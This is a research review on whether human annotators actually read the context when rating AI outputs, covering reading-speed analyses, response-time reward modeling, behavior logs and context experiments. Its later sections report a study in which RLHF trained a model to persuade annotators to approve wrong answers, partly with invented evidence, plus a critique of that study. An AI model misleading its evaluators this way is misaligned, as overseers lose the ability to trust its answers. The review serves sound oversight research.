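The clearest evidence of annotators working too fast to read comes from Karpinska and colleagues. They asked Mechanical Turk workers and three English teachers to rate short pieces of fiction from 1 to 5 on grammar, coherence, likability and relevance to the writing prompt. Reddit users wrote some of the stories, and GPT-2, a 2019 language model, generated the others. The researchers cut every story to at most 150 words, and the human-written ones averaged about 135.

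The worker with the 13-second median would have had to read at about 620 words per minute, even without spending any time on the prompt or the four ratings. The fastest teacher took about four times as long.

To see how common this was, the researchers removed everyone whose median time was under 40 seconds, which eliminated an average of 42% of the ratings, and between 20% and 72% in individual experiments. The paper's introduction describes the 42% as a share of workers, but the analysis counts ratings. The share of workers was probably smaller, because those who worked on several tasks at once were often among the most prolific. Stricter entry requirements made little difference, as the filter still removed 35% of ratings among workers with an approval rate of at least 99% and 10,000 approved tasks.

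However, 42% is not the share of stories that went unread. An average reader needs 34 seconds for 135 words, and a fast one needs 27, so someone who took 38 seconds could have read the story and rated it quickly. A worker who took two minutes may also have spent most of that time on something else.

| Annotator | Words to read | Time | Lowest speed for a full reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story pairs, slowest annotator's median | 900 | 418 seconds | 129 words per minute |
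| Story pairs, overall median | 900 | 312 seconds | 173 words per minute |
| Story pairs, fastest annotator's median | 900 | 108 seconds | 500 words per minute |
| Single stories, teachers' average | 135 | 70 seconds | 116 words per minute |
| Single stories, cut-off for fast workers | 135 | 40 seconds | 203 words per minute |
| Single stories, one fast worker's median | 135 | 13 seconds | 620 words per minute |

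Removing the fast workers raised the average coherence rating in one day's ratings of human-written stories from 3.92 to 4.33, close to the teachers' 4.38. The average for relevance barely changed, from 3.71 to 3.74, although relevance is the only one of the four qualities that requires reading the prompt. Careless ratings can have the same average as careful ones, so the small change doesn't show that the fast workers had read the prompts.

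The ratings of GPT-2's stories suggest that many workers paid little attention to the prompt. Workers who saw only these stories gave them 3.44 for relevance, about the same as the 3.46 other workers gave the human-written stories on one of the test days. The teachers gave GPT-2's stories 2.54 and the human-written ones 3.82. The teachers found relevance the easiest quality to judge in GPT-2's stories, which often strayed from the prompt within a few sentences.

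But poor reading can't be the whole explanation. Karpinska and colleagues recruited another group of workers from the same platform, with the same entry requirements, and showed them a human story and a GPT-2 story together. These workers rated the human story 3.49 for relevance and the GPT-2 story 2.70. At least some of the earlier workers may have read the prompt but lacked a standard to judge against.

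Average times would have hidden the problem. Crowd workers averaged 135 seconds on human-written stories even after the correction for multiple tabs, nearly twice the teachers' 70 seconds. A few very long times can outweigh many short ones, so medians for individual annotators are much more informative. On GPT-2's stories, the teachers' average rose to 87 seconds because they were trying to make sense of strange passages, while the crowd workers' average fell to 92 seconds.

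Task designers also influence the pace. Karpinska and colleagues paid $0.20 per story and assumed that each would take 50 to 55 seconds, or about $14 an hour. A worker who averaged 22 seconds would have earned about $33 an hour. *STORIUM* paid $0.50 for an assumed two minutes of work.

Some annotators who skim are following instructions. In *Re3* (2022), a study of a system for generating longer stories, the researchers told annotators to "quickly read or skim" two stories and said they expected the task to take about five minutes. At average speed, a person can read two stories of just under 600 words each in that time, with none left for the questions that followed.

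### Quick choices and strong preferences

Some researchers instead want to use response times to estimate how strongly an annotator prefers one response. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) cites a large psychology literature that links quick decisions with strong preferences. A common explanation is the drift-diffusion model, in which people accumulate noisy evidence for each option until it reaches a threshold, which happens sooner when one option is much better. If this held for annotation, developers could use response times to recover some of the information they lose when they record only which response won.

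Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, tested this idea. In one of their simulations, the average response time in seconds was

$$\frac{10}{|\Delta u| + 1}$$

where $\Delta u$ is the difference in value between the two responses. Two equally good responses take 10 seconds, a difference of 1 takes 5 seconds, and a difference of 4 takes 2 seconds.

Their method sorts comparisons from fastest to slowest and trains the reward model to give faster choices a larger gap in score. It only compares times within a group, such as items of similar length judged by the same annotator, because 60 seconds may be quick for one person and slow for another. Take two comparisons from the same group. Let $d_f$ be the score of the chosen response minus the score of the rejected one for the faster choice, and $d_s$ the same gap for the slower choice. Training tries to maximize

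$$\frac{e^{d_f}}{e^{d_f} + e^{d_s} + 1} \times \frac{e^{d_s}}{e^{d_s} + 1}$$

The first factor rewards the model for giving the faster choice the larger gap. The second is the ordinary Bradley-Terry probability for the slower choice. The product is 0.49 when the gap is 2 for the faster choice and 1 for the slower one, and 0.22 when the gaps are reversed.

On simulated data, the method matched standard training with 61% to 83% as many comparisons. But the simulations assumed that quick choices reflect strong preferences, and they included no annotators who chose quickly because they hadn't read the responses.

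For human data, Kaufmann and colleagues used MultiPref, a public dataset that records annotation times. It has more than 10,000 pairs of responses, with four annotations per pair, from 227 annotators. They trained reward models with several signals of preference strength and averaged the models' scores over 30 runs on RewardBench 2, a standard test for reward models.

| Signal of preference strength | RewardBench 2 score |
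|---|---|
| None (standard training on choices) | 52.6% |
| Response time | 47.2% |
| Random order | 47.7% |
| Annotator's own statement (slight or clear) | 53.2% |
| Agreement among the four annotations | 55.6% |

Response times were no more useful than random numbers, and using them was worse than ignoring them. On held-out MultiPref data, the model trained with response times did beat standard training, 72.4% to 70.9%, but a model trained on a random order reached 72.2%. The improvement therefore seems to have come from the training method rather than the times.

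One likely reason is that the recorded time included much more than choosing a response. MultiPref's annotators also compared the responses for helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness, stated how strong their preference was and gave justifications. An annotator with an obvious favorite might still take a long time to complete the form.

Text length was another problem, because a typical annotator's time correlated with it at 0.47, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Kaufmann and colleagues used agreement between annotators as a stand-in for preference strength. Its correlation with time was only −0.05 overall and −0.08 within a typical annotator's work. The latter weakened to −0.05 when they compared only texts of similar length. Annotators agreed slightly less about longer texts, so length partly explained even this weak correlation.

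The correlation of 0.47 suggests that annotators read at least some of the additional text in longer items, but it doesn't show how much. An annotator might spend 60 seconds on 200 words, 70 seconds on 500 and 80 seconds on 800. Time and length would then be perfectly correlated, even though each additional 300 words got only 10 seconds, a rate of 1,800 words per minute. Kaufmann and colleagues say that annotators may have skimmed or skipped parts of the longer texts.

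They also found a hint that some quick choices were careless. When they compared times across all annotators instead of within each person's work, the model did worse on held-out MultiPref data than the one trained on a random order. One explanation they offer is that habitually fast annotators gave poor labels, which the method treated as strong preferences. If so, comparing times across annotators would give extra weight to those who read least.

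A single annotation time, short or long, doesn't show how carefully someone read. An annotator who chooses after 20 seconds may have seen at once that one response answered the wrong question, or may have read neither. An annotator who takes four minutes could be checking a date against the source, struggling to separate two similar responses or answering the phone. Comparing annotators with their own usual pace helps to identify unusual items, but it doesn't reveal someone who skims everything, because skimming is their usual pace.

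Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that times may be more informative in simpler tasks, where annotators only make one choice. The times would then exclude form-filling but still combine reading and deciding. Showing the prompt and each response on separate screens, as Lopez-Cardona and colleagues did, would at least reveal how long an annotator had each text open.

### Clicks, scrolling and other traces

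Behavior logs can add detail to annotation times. Rzeszotarski and Kittur recorded clicks, key presses, scrolling, mouse movements, pauses and switches to other windows, then trained models to predict the quality of each submission from these records alone. They tried this on three Mechanical Turk tasks, and it worked better for simple activities than for reading.

In the first task, workers ticked the nouns in a list of 40 words. The model predicted with 83% accuracy whether a worker would get at least 80% of the words right, compared with 63% for always predicting a pass. This was partly because the number of boxes a worker ticked is closely related to the answer itself. Without click data, accuracy was 78%. In the second task, workers wrote tags for images, and the predicted quality correlated with human ratings at 0.59.

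The third task was the closest to context-grounded judgment. Workers read a passage from a test-preparation booklet and answered nine questions, getting 5.3 right on average. The correlation between predicted and actual scores was only 0.26, so the logs explained about 7% of the variation in comprehension. This estimate is uncertain because there were only 63 submissions.

The logs also recorded habits that had little to do with understanding. Many successful workers copied their answer to the one written question from the passage, so pauses between keystrokes became a sign of a lower score. Rzeszotarski and Kittur included an easy question to catch random clicking, and workers failed it in only four submissions. But workers could find its answer in the wording of another question, so they could pass it without reading the passage.

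*Your Behavior Signals Your Reliability* (Goyal, McDonnell and colleagues, 2018) found a similarly weak signal with more data. The study logged 106 workers as they made 3,984 judgments about whether a web page was relevant to a search topic. This task resembles preference annotation more closely than ticking nouns does, because workers had to check a text against a stated need. Always predicting that the worker was right would have been correct 65.6% of the time. Models that used behavior logs were correct 67.9% to 68.8% of the time when tested on workers who were not in the training data. A model adapted from the 2011 study was correct 60.4% of the time, which is worse than ignoring behavior.

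Weak predictions can still be useful when several people judge the same item. Goyal and colleagues used the logs to predict which labels were reliable, gave those labels more weight, and discarded the least promising ones. At the best setting, the combined labels were right 72.0% of the time, compared with 64.9% for a simple majority vote. To train their models, they needed expert judgments of which labels were correct, which preference datasets rarely have. A developer who used agreement between annotators instead would train the model to recognize typical behavior, which may include skimming.

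## Experiments that give or withhold context

Researchers test whether context affects annotators' choices by giving it to some annotators, withholding it from others and comparing the labels. Withholding context is also common in some fields. Yerukola, Zhou and colleagues note in *Don't Take This Out of Context!* (2023) that most research on rewriting text in a different style gave annotators none of the surrounding text.

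If the labels change when the context is removed, at least some annotators were using it. If they barely change, annotators may have ignored the context, or they may not have needed it because the better response was obvious anyway. For a single label, the expected change is roughly

$$\text{share of labels that change} \approx r \times c$$

where $r$ is the share of annotators who read and use the context, and $c$ is the share of items on which using it would reverse the choice. If 5% of labels change, everyone may have used the context and found that it mattered for 5% of items. Or only a quarter of annotators may have used it, and it mattered for 20%.

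Even when two groups of annotators see identical screens, their labels never agree completely. A fair test compares the effect of removing context with this ordinary disagreement. Most of the experiments below do not measure that disagreement.

### Contextualized Evaluations

In *Contextualized Evaluations*, Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024) ran the experiment closest to preference annotation, using prompts that leave out something an annotator needs to know. For example, a good answer to "Is coffee good for you?" depends on whether the user has high blood pressure. For each prompt, language models wrote follow-up questions and possible answers, and one consistent set of answers described an imaginary user. Prompts had about nine question-answer pairs on average.

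Annotators recruited through Prolific compared responses from three pairs of models, chose one response or declared a tie, and explained their choice. In the first setting, neither the annotators nor the models had the user's answers. In the second, only the annotators had them. In the third, the models also had them and wrote new responses to suit the user. Three annotators judged each of 100 examples for every pair of models in every setting, giving 2,700 ratings.

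| Models compared | Who had the context | Agreement | First model won | Second model won | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash | Nobody | 70.7% | 40% | 49% | 11% |
| | Annotators | 75.0% | 41% | 51% | 9% |
| | Annotators and models | 76.0% | 53% | 33% | 14% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B | Nobody | 66.0% | 59% | 38% | 4% |
| | Annotators | 71.3% | 46% | 36% | 18% |
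| | Annotators and models | 74.7% | 56% | 24% | 20% |
| Gemma 2 27B and Jamba 1.5 Large | Nobody | 71.3% | 39% | 54% | 7% |
| | Annotators | 74.0% | 37% | 50% | 13% |
| | Annotators and models | 74.3% | 49% | 34% | 16% |

Agreement here means the average share of annotators who gave the majority answer. It would be 67% if every group of three split two to one, so annotators disagreed often in all three settings.

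When only the human annotators had the context, their agreement rose by 3 to 5 points, but none of these increases was statistically significant. Their one significant increase was 8.7 points for Claude and Llama when those models had the context too, but the responses had also changed. Agreement rose more among language models acting as judges, by 8 to 11 points when only the judges had the context, and all of these increases were significant.

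Malaviya and colleagues report that context can reverse which of two models wins. Among human annotators, this happened for two of the three pairs, but only when the models had written new responses with the context. When only the annotators had the context, they favored the same model as annotators without it in every pair. The largest shift was for Claude, whose share of wins fell from 59% to 46% while ties rose from 4% to 18%. The researchers left out examples with no majority, so each figure is based on only about 80 examples, and the shift could be due to chance.

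The context may have changed so little partly because neither model was given any information about the user before writing its response. Two generic answers about coffee may serve someone with high blood pressure equally badly, which would also explain some of the additional ties.

When annotators had the context, the share of their explanations that cited surface features fell by 5 to 7 percentage points. However, the other category, content-based reasons, included how well a response fitted the context, which annotators without the context could not cite. Some annotators may have mentioned the context while still being swayed by formatting.

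A more serious problem is that annotators with context had to mark whether each response met each of the user's stated constraints before choosing. With about nine constraints and two responses, they made around 18 checks, while annotators without context went straight to their choice. The experiment therefore cannot separate the effect of seeing context from the effect of being made to use it. On an ordinary annotation page, annotators might skim the constraints or skip them entirely.

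The checks could have raised agreement on their own, because annotators who count satisfied constraints share a way to decide. Agreement was 77% to 83% for responses that met different numbers of constraints, which fits this explanation. The size of the increase is unclear, though, because the paper gives the same baseline for these figures as for the language-model judges.

### Earlier turns of a conversation

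Siro, Aliannejadi and de Rijke (2024), in *Context Does Matter*, varied how much of a conversation annotators saw but did not ask them to check responses against it point by point. Mechanical Turk workers judged movie recommendations from 40 conversations after seeing none, three or seven of the earlier messages. Messages averaged 14 words, so seven came to only about 100 words.

Three workers judged whether each recommendation was relevant to the user's request. In a separate task, three workers who could also see the user's next message judged how useful the response was. The table gives their agreement as Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

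| What workers saw besides the current exchange | Relevance | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| Three earlier messages | 0.61 | 0.68 |
| Seven earlier messages | 0.70 | 0.56 |
| The user's original request | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| A summary written by GPT-4 | 0.60 | 0.63 |

Workers who saw no earlier messages rated more recommendations as relevant, probably because they saw nothing that contradicted the recommendations. An annotator who skips the context when comparing two responses may likewise assume that both fit the conversation, and then choose between them for other reasons.

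Workers who saw no earlier messages and workers who saw seven gave the same relevance label to only 61% of responses. The kappas imply that two workers shown the same messages agreed roughly 70% to 85% of the time, so ordinary disagreement probably doesn't explain the whole difference. At least some workers must have read and used the earlier messages. The workers may have been more attentive than usual, since Siro and colleagues had them count the messages and name the last movie mentioned in the response, and rejected 10% of submitted tasks.

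The usefulness ratings are harder to interpret. Only 15% of them matched between workers who saw no earlier messages and workers who saw seven, although random answers on this three-point scale would match about a third of the time. Either the extra context shifted the ratings systematically or there was an error in the calculation.

Agreement on usefulness was also lower with seven messages than with three. The researchers explain that the full conversation sometimes conflicted with the user's next message. For instance, the system might repeat an earlier suggestion, which looks unhelpful, but the user might then say they would watch the movie. Workers who noticed both had a harder decision, so reading more could reduce agreement.

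The user's original request produced the highest agreement on both questions. Users in this dataset tended to state their preference early and keep to it, so one sentence could replace most of the conversation. This would work less well if a user changed their mind halfway through.

### Comments judged with and without the previous comment

Researchers have tested the effect of context with much more data on judging whether online comments are toxic, though this task differs from comparing AI responses. Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues (2020), in *Toxicity Detection*, showed 250 comments from Wikipedia discussions to two groups of workers. One group saw only the comment, while the other also saw the previous comment and the discussion title. The groups' labels differed for 13 comments, or 5.2%.

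This figure is low mainly because most comments were plainly harmless. The group without context labeled 11 comments toxic and the group with context labeled 16, but they agreed on only seven. They disagreed about the other 13 of the 20 comments that at least one group considered toxic. Some of this is probably ordinary disagreement, since each group had only three judgments per comment.

Xenos, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2021), in *Toxicity Detection can be Sensitive to the Conversational Context*, found similar stability in a set of 10,000 comments. When new annotators saw the previous comment, 94.7% of comments kept the same label. One exception they give is "Keep the hell out", which sounds hostile on its own but was a reply to a comment asking for the title of a movie. The original annotators and the new ones came from different groups, so context may not account for every change.

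*"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026), a reanalysis of the same comments, provides better evidence that annotators read the previous comment. Annotators who couldn't see it were 2.48 times as likely to call a reply toxic when the previous comment was toxic, compared with 3.36 times for those who could. Seeing the previous comment therefore made their labels depend more on it, but may not have made them more accurate. The earlier comment could reveal that a reply was an insult, or its hostility could make a harmless reply look worse. For three language models, the link between the two comments was instead weaker when they saw both, so they would be a poor substitute for people in this kind of experiment.

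The previous comment was short enough to read in seconds. In preliminary tests, Pavlopoulos and colleagues found that workers given more of the preceding comments tended to ignore the context completely. The researchers therefore added a question asking whether the previous comment was less toxic, more toxic or equally toxic, which made workers consider it. Because the 5.2% figure comes from workers who had to answer this question, it may overstate how much people use context when nothing requires them to. The constraint checks in Contextualized Evaluations have the same problem.

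The observation about longer threads comes from pilot work and has no published rate, but it is still one of the most direct reports of annotators leaving available context unread. Xenos and colleagues warn more generally that the more context researchers provide, the harder it is to ensure that annotators have taken it into account.

### Sentences and whole documents in translation

Machine translation researchers have long asked people to judge sentences in isolation. In 2018, Hassan and colleagues used this method to argue that a Chinese-to-English system had matched professional translators. Läubli, Sennrich and Volk's *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?* (2018) tested whether that conclusion held for whole news articles, which averaged about eight sentences.

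Professional translators compared the system's output with a human translation, choosing one or declaring a tie. Four of them saw the Chinese source and judged which translation conveyed its meaning better, while another four judged which was better English without seeing the source. Everyone judged both isolated sentences and whole articles, but the design was meant to ensure that nobody judged the same text both ways, according to *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human–Machine Parity in Language Translation* (Läubli, Castilho and colleagues, 2020).

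| Judgment | Text shown | Preferred machine | Tie | Preferred human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning, with source | Sentence | 49.5% | 9.1% | 41.4% |
| Meaning, with source | Article | 37.0% | 11.0% | 52.0% |
| English only | Sentence | 32% | 17% | 51% |
| English only | Article | 22% | 29% | 50% |

When the translators judged meaning from single sentences, they had no significant preference, but when they saw whole articles, they significantly preferred the human translation. Some errors are visible only when sentences are compared. In one article, the system gave the same app three names: "Twitter Move Car", "WeChat mobile" and "WeChat Move".

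Agreement between translators barely changed, however. Two translators chose the same label for meaning 50% of the time when they saw sentences and 49% when they saw whole articles, so a team that monitored only agreement would have concluded that showing the whole article made no difference.

The results come from very few people. Läubli and colleagues had to exclude the sentence judgments of two of the four translators who compared meaning, because the sentences they judged overlapped with the articles they judged. Of the remaining two, one preferred the machine translation for 42% of sentences and 20% of articles. The other's preference barely changed, from 57% of sentences to 52% of articles.

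These translators read the English carefully. The researchers planted items in which they had scrambled all but the first and last tenth of one translation, and the translators failed to prefer the genuine translation on just 1 of 40 articles and 5 of 128 sentences. However, these items don't test whether the translators read the Chinese, because anyone can spot scrambled English without it.

Another difficulty in applying these results to preference annotation is that an article gives the translator more of the translation being judged as well as more of the source. Someone could notice the app's three names without reading any Chinese, and the preference for machine translation also fell among translators who had no source. The experiment shows that people catch more errors when they see a whole response, but it is weaker evidence that they check a response against a document.

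Grundkiewicz, Junczys-Dowmunt and colleagues (2021), in *On User Interfaces for Large-Scale Document-Level Human Evaluation of Machine Translation Outputs*, studied a similar change on a much larger scale. Annotators in an annual translation competition saw one sentence at a time in 2019 and whole documents in 2020. More than 1,200 took part each year. The average time for 200 sentences rose from 66 minutes to 111, an increase of 68%. Annotators spent 37% longer on documents of fewer than 10 sentences and 74% longer on those of more than 20.

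Annotators spent most of the additional time early in a document, taking 66% longer on the first three sentences and 20% longer on the last three. Grundkiewicz and colleagues conclude that annotators were reading ahead, which is plausible. But the texts and translation systems also differed between the two years, and a full page takes longer to navigate.

Annotators could change any sentence score until they finished the document, but they revised only 1.9% of the scores. They may have read ahead and scored each sentence with the rest of the document in mind, or later sentences may rarely have affected their opinion of earlier ones. Distinguishing between these explanations would require scores for the same translations under both interfaces.

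### News articles that barely affected ratings

*Revisiting the Gold Standard* (2022) provides the strongest sign that annotators had a document but made little use of it. Mechanical Turk workers who had passed a qualification test rated twelve systems' summaries of 100 news articles from 1 to 5. In one condition, workers saw only the summaries and imagined the article. In the other, they had the article and judged whether each summary contained all of the article's important points and nothing else, which they could not do properly without reading it.

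Showing annotators the article made almost no difference to how the systems ranked. Their average scores with and without it had a correlation of 0.93. In a related comparison that included newer models, GPT-3 came first either way, scoring 3.72 without the article and 3.76 with it. The human-written summaries came last both times.

For individual summaries the correlation was lower, at 0.53, but noise in the ratings could explain this, so it may not mean that the article affected many ratings. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.35 without the article and 0.22 with it. By a rough calculation, averages of three ratings this noisy would correlate at about 0.53 even if the article had no effect on anyone. That expected correlation could be higher if the same people rated a summary in both conditions, since their personal tastes would carry over.

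The researchers also looked at four workers who had each rated around 20 examples. A worker's initial rating of a summary, made without the article, predicted that worker's rating with the article better (a correlation of 0.40) than ratings from colleagues who also had the article did (0.19).

This is what one would expect if workers barely read the articles, but it doesn't prove that they skipped them, because the experiment didn't measure how much they read. Workers who like detailed summaries may still like them after reading the article carefully. The summary alone may also have been a good guide to quality, especially if the systems rarely made errors that only the article would reveal.

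### The missing experiment

The experiments with movie recommendations and online comments show that people can use context when it is short. The pilot with longer comment threads and the ratings of news summaries suggest that they use it less when there is more to read. But the tasks and annotators differed, and none of the experiments directly measured how much of the available context people read. They therefore can't show how often annotators skip context that would have changed their choice.

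A better experiment would use pairs of responses where the context determines which one is correct. For example, two responses might give different notice periods for a lease. Researchers could prepare two versions of the lease that differ only in the clause stating the period, so that each response is correct for one version. Each annotator would see one version and choose a response, without first answering comprehension questions or completing a checklist.

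Annotators who ignore the lease would choose the first response equally often with either version. Let $s$ be how often they do so, and $r$ the share of annotators who find the clause and use it correctly. The first response would then win with probability

$$r + (1-r)s$$

when the lease supports it, and $(1-r)s$ when the lease supports the other response. The difference is exactly $r$. If 30% of annotators use the clause and the rest choose the first response 80% of the time because it looks better, it wins 86% of the time with one version and 56% with the other. The 30-point difference gives the share who used the lease, however attractive the first response is.

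A group that had to answer questions about the lease before choosing would separate the effect of having context from the effect of being made to use it. Another group could receive an irrelevant document, to test whether additional text alone affects choices. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) includes such a test for language models judging safety, and irrelevant information made little difference to most of them. None of the experiments with people described here included a test of irrelevant text.

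Researchers could also vary the length of the lease and the position of the clause, to see how $r$ changes.

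## Judging answers about documents too long to read in the time allowed

An annotator who has three minutes for a 5,000-token text, which takes about 16 minutes to read, will leave much of it unread. It is harder to establish how often this causes annotators to misjudge an answer. Measuring that requires questions that have a known answer and depend on the document. Researchers have often taken such questions from a dataset named QuALITY.

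### Questions written to defeat skimming

*QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021) is a multiple-choice test built from 381 texts averaging 5,159 tokens. Most are science fiction stories, and the rest are magazine articles and other non-fiction. The researchers hired 22 writers, half of whom had taught English or literature, to read the texts in full and write questions with four possible answers.

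Mechanical Turk workers then checked every question in two ways. In the timed check, five workers read the question and the options, saw the text for 40 seconds, and had five more seconds to answer after it disappeared. They could skim the text or search it in the browser. In the untimed check, three to five workers read the whole text and answered 20 questions about it, which took them 50 to 60 minutes. Writers earned a bonus for each question that most timed workers got wrong and most untimed workers got right.

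The timed workers answered 48.2% of questions correctly, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. When groups of three new people answered a sample of the questions without a time limit, their majority answer was correct 93.5% of the time. The dataset's hard subset consists of the questions that most timed workers got wrong, about half of the final set. Untimed groups still got 89.1% of those right.

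Timed workers improved with practice, from 39.5% correct in the first round to 58.4% in the last, probably because they found better ways to search. An experienced annotator may therefore do considerably better than a new one under the same time limit. However, workers may have answered some questions correctly without reading the text. One language model got 43.3% right from the questions and options alone. It had trained on many similar questions, which the workers had not, but people can also rule out an implausible option without reading the text.

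For *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) hired five people through Surge AI, a data-labeling company, and gave them five minutes for each of 100 QuALITY questions. Four of them averaged 48.6%, almost the same as the workers who had 45 seconds. The researchers excluded the fifth, who scored 89%. They thought this person was an unusually talented speed-reader, but could not rule out cheating. Including the fifth person would raise the average to about 57%.

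The two groups differed in other ways, so this doesn't show that the extra four minutes were useless. Pang and colleagues' workers had more practice and earned a bonus for each correct answer, while Bowman and colleagues did not directly reward accuracy. Four people is also a very small sample. Still, hiring more annotators does little good if none of them has found the relevant passage. Pooling the four people's answers, with more weight on the confident ones, raised accuracy only to 50.0%.

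The four people were unsure of their answers, with an average confidence of 38%. Being able to question a language model about the text raised their average confidence to 75% and their accuracy to 76.8%.

### Three minutes to check an answer

Preference annotators judge answers a model has already written. This may be easier than finding the answer themselves, or harder if the model's argument for a wrong answer is convincing. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using questions from QuALITY. They cut each question down to two options, the correct answer and the most tempting wrong one. A small language model chose one and wrote an argument for it.

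The researchers recruited 45 people and dropped 10 after a training round, mainly for low accuracy or for agreeing blindly with the model. The remaining 35 annotators were native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students. They saw the question, both options, the model's answer and argument, and the full text. They had three minutes to rate their confidence in one answer or the other, on a scale with "not sure" in the middle. They earned $3 for a correct judgment and $1.50 for an incorrect one.

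Annotators judged the model's answers before and after reinforcement learning. The researchers ran the training twice, each time with a different reward model. One was a task-specific model trained on people's judgments of answers and arguments about QuALITY texts. The other was a general model trained on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users enter prompts and compare two models' replies.

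| Reward model | Judgments that were wrong, before training | After | Wrong answers approved, before training | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task-specific | 42.9% | 58.5% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| General | 40.8% | 48.2% | 46.7% | 70.2% |

Annotators misjudged 41% to 43% of answers even before the model had trained on any feedback; they would have misjudged 50% by guessing at random. Lack of effort probably doesn't explain this, since they used the full three minutes on average.

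To compare these results with those from four-option questions, suppose that people either know the answer or guess at random. If $a$ is their accuracy and $g$ is the accuracy of pure guessing, the share of questions they know is

$$k = \frac{a - g}{1 - g}$$

| Annotators | Time with the text | Options | Correct | Share known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pang and colleagues, all timed rounds | 40 seconds | 4 | 48.2% | 31% |
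| Pang and colleagues, last timed round | 40 seconds | 4 | 58.4% | 45% |
| Bowman and colleagues, without AI help | 5 minutes | 4 | 48.6% | 31% |
| Wen and colleagues, before training | 3 minutes | 2 | 57.1% to 59.2% | 14% to 18% |
| Pang and colleagues, majority of three | No limit | 4 | 93.5% | 91% |

Wen and colleagues' annotators did worst among those with a time limit, but they may not have read any less carefully than the others. The wrong option was the most tempting one available, so a guess was probably right less than half of the time. The researchers also counted "not sure" as disagreeing with the model, so annotators who were unsure were marked wrong whenever the model was right. The annotators also saw an argument that often supported the wrong answer.

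### False positives

The false positive rate here is the share of wrong answers that annotators approve, so it can rise even if the model is right just as often. The table below uses made-up round numbers close to the real ones. In it, the model gives 100 answers, 50 of them right, both before and after training.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers approved | 30 | 30 |
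| Right answers rejected | 20 | 20 |
| Wrong answers rejected | 30 | 17 |
| Wrong answers approved (false positives) | 20 | 33 |
| False positive rate | 20 of 50, or 40% | 33 of 50, or 66% |
| Judgments that were wrong | 40 of 100, or 40% | 53 of 100, or 53% |
| All answers approved | 50 of 100, or 50% | 63 of 100, or 63% |

A developer who tracked only approval would see a 13-point improvement in a model that had not improved. In the real study, approval rose by 6.0 points with the task-specific reward model and 9.4 with the general one, while correctness barely changed. Wen and colleagues calculated the false positive rates only from questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the increase in those rates doesn't come from a change in which questions it missed.

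Error rates rose for 71% of annotators with one reward model and 76% with the other, so a few gullible people cannot explain the increase. Before training, the model's arguments for wrong answers were often inconsistent or irrelevant, and annotators noticed. After training, the arguments were more coherent and included more evidence, some of it invented. The model supported one wrong answer about academic publishing with made-up statistics, which the annotator cited as a reason to agree.

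The researchers also trained a version of the model that was rewarded only for choosing the correct answer. Its accuracy improved, and annotators' false positive rate rose much less. They often chose "not sure" because its explanations were unconvincing. This suggests that the extra errors came from rewarding persuasive arguments rather than from reinforcement learning itself.

### A reward model that never saw the story

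Wen and colleagues present their results as an unintended effect of standard training. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) dispute this in *Is the evidence in "Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF" valid?*, after examining the code. They found that the reward models scored each answer using the question, the options and the argument, but not the story. The language model was given part of the story during training, but the software cut the story off after fewer than 500 tokens, less than a tenth of an average text. By GPT-4o's estimate, 86% to 88% of the shortened examples did not contain enough information to answer the question.

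In this setup, the language model usually couldn't work out the right answer and the reward model couldn't recognize it, so training could only teach the language model to sound right. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the original training with the general reward model, the language model ended up choosing the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

They then gave both models the whole story, switched to a newer language model with a context window long enough to hold it, and had that model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed at about 50% in the original study.

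Because they had changed several things at once, they also ran a version with the new model and the reasoning but without the full story. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so access to the story seems to account for most of the gain. But accuracy didn't fall as the reward rose, which it had done in their repeat of the original training, so the missing story cannot fully explain that decline. They withheld the story from both models, so the result doesn't show how much of the damage comes from a judge that cannot check the answer.

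The original team replied that they had deliberately withheld the story from the reward model to imitate people who don't have time to check a long text against every answer. They also argued that common training software cuts long inputs short, and that many companies lack the computing power to avoid this.

The comparison with hurried people is reasonable, but the setup was more extreme than the situation it was meant to imitate. The study's annotators had the story for three minutes and did somewhat better than chance before training, while the reward model had no story to check answers against. Chandna and colleagues slightly overstate their other objection, that the paper never mentions these limits. An appendix table lists the training inputs, which don't include the story, but the paper doesn't discuss the omission.

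Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study, so their critique has little bearing on its findings. The error rates of 41% to 43% come from annotators judging the model before the disputed training. The higher rates after that training are still evidence that people with three minutes approve most wrong answers when the arguments are persuasive enough. The critique does raise doubt about whether ordinary training produces a model that persuasive. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human feedback can create an incentive to mislead, but doubt that this study shows how strong that incentive is in practice.

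They also did not rerun the training with the task-specific reward model, which had produced the largest increase in errors, or ask people to judge the corrected model. Because the corrected model was 72% accurate, even an annotator who approved every answer would be wrong only 28% of the time, though their false positive rate would be 100%. The corrected model's remaining mistakes might also be just as convincing as the original's.

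### When searching can replace reading

Some questions about long documents are easy to answer in under a minute. Pang and colleagues mixed gold questions into the timed check, such as one asking who spoke a particular line, which workers could answer by searching for the quoted words. The same workers, under the same time limit, got 83.8% of the gold questions right and 48.2% of the ordinary ones, so the difference came from the questions.

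*Ref-Long* shows that people can answer some questions about long inputs quickly and accurately by searching instead of reading everything. Two PhD students worked on inputs of 24 documents, each about 1,000 tokens long. Each document contained five planted sentences about a little penguin counting some number of stars, and the students had to list every document that mentioned a particular number. They kept a record of which numbers appeared in which documents. They spent about 124 seconds on each input, and their lists were exactly right for 92% of tasks. If they recorded all 120 planted sentences, they processed about one per second. They could ignore the rest of the text because the planted sentences had nothing to do with the surrounding essays.

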